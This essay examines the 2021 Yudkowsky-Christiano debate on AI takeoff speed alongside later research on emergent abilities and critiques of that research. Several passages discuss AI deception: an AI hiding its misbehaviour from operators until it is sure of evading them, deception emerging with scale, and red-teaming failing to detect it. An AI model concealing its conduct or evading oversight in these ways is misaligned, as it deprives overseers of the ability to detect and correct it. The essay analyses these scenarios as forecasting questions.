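Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in September 2021, before Wei and colleagues published their survey of emergent abilities and a year and a half before Schaeffer and colleagues replied to it. The two were already discussing GPT-3, loss curves and sudden abilities, and later readers associated the new findings with one position or the other.

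### The exchange of 2021

Christiano expects developers to build somewhat weaker versions of very powerful AI first, and those versions to transform the world. Yudkowsky granted that such precursors usually exist in some sense, but denied that their effects must be nearly as large. He wrote that an almost critical nuclear pile existed only an hour before the first critical one, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not slower aeroplanes.

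Yudkowsky's best illustration is the multiplication factor in a chain reaction, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. He compared a factor of 0.999, which would reduce a million neutrons to about 45 after 10,000 generations, with a factor of 1.001, which would turn them into about 22 billion. A tiny, continuous change in the factor can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. He expected something similar from AI that improves itself, with perhaps only a month between a mediocre self-improver and a great one.

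He also argued that behaviour can change abruptly even when the ability behind it grows steadily. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators would expect to be caught, so it would do nothing suspicious, while one that was certain of hiding everything might misbehave. Its skill at concealment could improve steadily from the first point to the second, but the operators would see no misbehaviour until the end.

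Christiano's answer was mainly economic. He argued that large jumps happen where few people have invested, and that developers will invest enormous sums in AI before it becomes decisive. In a follow-up discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Christiano thought Yudkowsky still overestimated the size of the jump, and attributed the rapid progress to how little anyone had previously invested in Go. He also argued in the first discussion that if some AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, an earlier system could have done so in a month and would have got there first.

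This view allows for a very fast takeoff. Christiano described AI doubling the speed of AI research over periods of 12, 6 and then 3 months. If each doubling continued to take half as long as the one before, ten doublings would take just under 24 months, with the last seven taking less than three months in total. Research would then be about a thousand times as fast as at the start, without a jump at any point.

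He said he would expect a jump in some circumstances, for example if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds, or if spending on AI research and development went from $100 billion in all previous years combined to $1 trillion in a single year.

Christiano also asked whether graphs of loss against model size would look distinctive when developers reached what Yudkowsky called the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky asked whether the invention of the transformer had made such graphs jump, and Christiano thought it had not, at least not by much. Yudkowsky then said that a world-ending technology might at first bring no big improvement on existing tasks but do well on less popular ones, where it improved much faster with scale. So a smooth loss curve, or even smooth scores on familiar tests, would be only weak evidence against his view. That makes the view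 hard to test, and Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit for past surprises without saying beforehand what he expected.

### The argument over GPT-3's abilities

Readers took up the same question in the comments. Matthew Barnett plotted the perplexity of successive language models on a standard text dataset and estimated that GPT-3 was only one or two years ahead of the trend. The writer Gwern replied that GPT-3 was important because of the abilities that came with that score, not the score itself, and challenged Barnett to find anyone who had predicted in 2018 the model size at which they would appear.

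Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern and compared the gradualist argument to a shell game. As he described it, abilities jump, someone points to a smooth curve underneath, and the audience is then supposed to expect future AI's abilities to improve smoothly. He allowed that someone who had watched the same history unfold on other planets might be able to predict the jumps from the smooth curves, but he said nobody on Earth knew where on the curves the jumps would come.

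Christiano called the objection bogus. He was willing to forecast how many jobs AI would do, how much people would pay for it, and how it would score on any existing benchmark, and he invited Yudkowsky to propose other measures. So he was predicting that usefulness itself would rise gradually, not inferring gradual abilities from a smooth loss curve. He expected the size of the visible steps to depend on when companies released their models.

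Another commenter, RomanS, had seen preliminary results from BIG-bench. From 10 million to 10 billion parameters, the combined score rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same amount. Above 10 billion parameters, the score rose roughly in proportion to size. RomanS suggested that a runaway takeoff could begin when a developer merely doubled the size of a future model that was still useless at most tasks.

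A reply pointed out that a score with a maximum can't keep accelerating, and that contributors had probably submitted tasks that small models failed and large ones could learn. That choice of tasks would make the combined score accelerate. RomanS accepted that this could produce the pattern, since contributors had favoured the hardest tasks they could think of.

One commenter forecast at least two cases in 2022, and at least a hundred by 2030, in which a hundredfold increase in model size led to a disproportionate gain in ability. In this forecast, a takeoff would be an unusually large jump that set off others, with perhaps a one-in-three chance that the rest followed within days. Many jumps would therefore be compatible with gradualism until one set off others. The commenter guessed that this was closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's.

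### Unpredictability as a reason for caution

In October 2021, Steinhardt forecast in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* that new behaviours would appear routinely as models grew, some of them quite suddenly. His example was hacking, which could enable new kinds of misuse before anyone had time to respond. He also expected deception to emerge as models became better at planning and more aware of their situation.

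In early 2022 he used this to criticise forecasting by extrapolation. He argued that machine learning had already gone through several qualitative changes, at shortening intervals, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the past should expect existing trends to break more often. He acknowledged that his short list might favour recent and striking cases. He also thought that empirical findings often carry over surprisingly far to larger models, so he was only warning against relying on trends alone.

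Steinhardt's forecast was also milder than a prediction of abrupt takeoff. He estimated that new abilities take between six months and five years to go from first signs to being everywhere. He called that fast because institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology. Even a takeoff that was continuous by any definition could happen faster than institutions can respond.

After Wei and colleagues published their survey, a user named aog shared it on the forum LessWrong and listed the 2021 discussion as related reading. aog had previously argued against the idea that AI would suddenly cross a threshold of general intelligence and take off. aog conceded that the survey was strong evidence that language models "often have surprising jumps in capabilities", but did not think it settled the debate about a threshold.

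Public warnings were less precise about the difference. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in giant AI experiments and warning of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a television report saying that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills nobody expected them to have. It points out that no scientific definition of emergence included models teaching themselves.

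CSET's own case for caution is more modest. If models suddenly became able, at some scale, to find and exploit serious software flaws, people would have less time to prepare than if the ability had grown predictably. That concern doesn't depend on how takeoff goes, because a sudden gain in hacking alone could do great damage even if AI in general improved steadily.

### The metric paper as reassurance

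The metric paper prompted equally broad conclusions in the other direction. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concluded from it that nobody needs to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Schaeffer told the institute that AGI might still have huge consequences, but "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

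Schaeffer and colleagues had claimed less than this, since they explained away only some of the reported jumps. Predicting AGI's arrival would also require choosing the right measure beforehand.

Stanford HAI also calls jumps on graphs of test scores "sharp left turns". In AI safety, that phrase usually refers to the fear that a system's abilities will extend to many new areas at once while its good behaviour does not. Rescoring arithmetic tests can't rule this out, because the change would be in how widely the system generalizes.

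In December 2023 the dispute reached the US Congress, when the leaders of the House science committee wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology about its new AI safety programme. Members of both parties signed the letter (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). CSET reports that the committee described the work of Wei and colleagues as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". This was too strong, since the critics did not dispute that larger models could do things smaller ones could not.

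Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, drew the most explicit conclusion about danger in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024). He described hearing his five-year-old whisper instructions to his three-year-old as they tried to mislead him in a game of hide-and-seek. He argued that people learn to deceive gradually and that AI will too, so we will see the danger well in advance and have plenty of time to stop it. He cited the metric paper in support and pointed out that AlphaGo's victory followed years of steady improvement in Go programs.

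Deception is a difficult example for this argument. Ng's children gave themselves away because they didn't know how loud they were. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI that is fairly good at concealment knows that it would probably fail, so it doesn't try. Its ability would grow gradually, as Ng expects, but observers would see fewer attempts just as the ability became dangerous. Ng is confident only if monitoring and red-teaming continue. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, which might reveal a skill that the model doesn't use unprompted, but only if the tests were designed to look for it.

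### The argument for a discontinuity

These writers mostly drew single inferences from the findings. To get from emergent abilities all the way to an abrupt takeoff, someone would need five premises:

1. Some abilities rise sharply with scale.
2. The rise reflects a change in the model, not only in its score.
3. The rise takes place within one step of development, such as the step from one model to its successor.
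4. Nobody can foresee it.
5. The abilities that matter for takeoff behave in this way, and they arrive together.

The claim that abilities rise sharply is weakest for the early cases, several of which turned out to follow smooth S-shaped curves once researchers had data from more models. Defenders of the claim can point to induction heads as a better case, but those are a narrow skill that appears abruptly as a single model trains, not as models get larger.

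Schaeffer and colleagues criticized the second premise, that the model itself changes. A defender can reply, as Wei and Barak do, that a person who needs a fully correct answer gains it suddenly, however the probabilities change. This is a good reply, but if the probabilities improved gradually, careful testers could have noticed, so the jump in usefulness is less likely to come without warning.

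Whether a rise fits within one step of development depends on how far apart successive models are. Edouard Harris, another commenter on the 2021 exchange, accepted that every curve looks gradual if one zooms in far enough. But developers scale up in separate steps, and a single step can carry a model far up the curve, as happened with GPT-3's arithmetic. The steps between leading models have since become smaller, at least across the industry as a whole. Yudkowsky answers that the decisive system may not come from the main line of development. Someone might spend $1 billion on an approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, so there would never be a model of intermediate scale. Christiano thinks competition makes this unlikely once developers are spending heavily on every promising approach. Test scores can't settle this disagreement because it is about companies and investors.

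Wei and colleagues wrote only that the rise could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' scores, so the claim that nobody can foresee it goes well beyond their paper. Researchers have since made some good forecasts by other methods, and people can also get better at judging progress. CSET describes forecasting competitions run by Steinhardt, where participants in 2021 badly underestimated how well models would do on certain tests in 2022. A year later, their forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate.

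Abilities that are hard to test at all remain difficult to forecast. CSET cites an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, on whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Teams with and without access to a model spent hundreds of hours writing and scoring plans, and the models did not seem to help. Nobody has an obvious continuous measure for predicting from this result the scale at which a later model would help. So a defender can still say that some dangerous abilities are unforeseeable in practice, but not that emergence makes forecasting impossible.

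The argument depends most on its last premise, which the findings on emergence support least. On BIG-bench, performance on different tasks rose at different model sizes with no clear pattern, which fits poorly with the idea that important abilities arrive together. Yudkowsky remarked that many things seemed to click at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but the gap in size between those two models is so wide that even abilities that appear at quite different sizes within it will seem to arrive together.

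Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from human evolution instead. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet humans can build spaceships and chimpanzees can't. He infers that a small change in design can extend a mind's abilities to many fields at once. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build spaceships, so that ability could change abruptly as a side effect, whereas AI developers are directly trying to make their systems useful. Yudkowsky objects that this explains why the human case might not apply but gives no reason to expect AI progress to be smooth.

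Barnett suggested another explanation, drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In his account, humans came to dominate mainly because they could accumulate knowledge across generations, not because each person was much cleverer than an ape. The shift from no accumulation to some happens only once, so an AI that accumulated knowledge slightly faster than people would have no comparable advantage in an economy that already accumulates it. Others in the thread doubted that this limits AI, since an AI can copy itself and think faster than a person. With only one historical case, the evidence doesn't strongly favour any of these explanations.

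### The argument for continuity

The opposing argument has fewer steps:

1. Loss falls smoothly with scale.
2. Abilities follow loss.
3. Abilities therefore grow smoothly.
4. Takeoff will therefore be continuous.

The smooth fall in loss is the best-supported premise in either argument. The exceptions have been minor, such as the small bump when induction heads form. A deeper objection is that the trend may not continue. Gwern argued that progress consists of a series of S-curves, each from a new method that takes over as the last one levels off. In that case, the overall trend continues only if somebody finds the next method. A gradualist can reply that many researchers are looking for it, which repeats Christiano's point about investment.

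Abilities follow loss only loosely, because the relation between loss and score differs greatly from task to task. In 2021, one commenter said they would be surprised if many abilities had a strongly non-linear relation to perplexity, and named arithmetic as a possible exception. The BIG-bench tasks that Wei's co-authors later judged emergent show that exceptions were clearly not rare under the scores people were using, though they don't refute the commenter, since the scoring rule explains some of them. Reasoning models further weaken the claim that abilities follow loss, because they became much more capable without a matching fall in loss.

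Even if ability depended on loss alone, it might not grow smoothly in any helpful sense. The neutron example shows how a small, steady change in one quantity can produce an enormous change in another. Ng would respond by tracking the quantity that changes steadily, such as the number of correct digits in an answer. CSET objects that researchers devised such measures only after seeing the jumps, and that devising them beforehand is hard for complex tasks. The premise is therefore stronger as an account of what happened inside the models than as a reason to expect advance warning.

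Yudkowsky attacked the last step, from smooth abilities to a continuous takeoff, in 2021, before anyone had made the argument from metrics. He denied that small changes in technology usually produce small changes in what an AI can think, or that these in turn produce small changes in the world. A system slightly better than its predecessor might be the first that can improve itself without help, or the first that can evade its operators. Christiano's reply, which doesn't depend on loss curves, is that people will put each weaker system to use as soon as doing so is profitable, so its effects will already be large when the stronger one arrives.

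Someone who accepts Christiano's reply has an economic reason to expect continuity, one that would still hold if many abilities turned out to jump. But it is less reassuring than Schaeffer's or Ng's remarks suggest, because seeing a change coming is useful only if there is time to act on it. In Christiano's example of ever-shorter doublings, most of the acceleration comes in the last few months.
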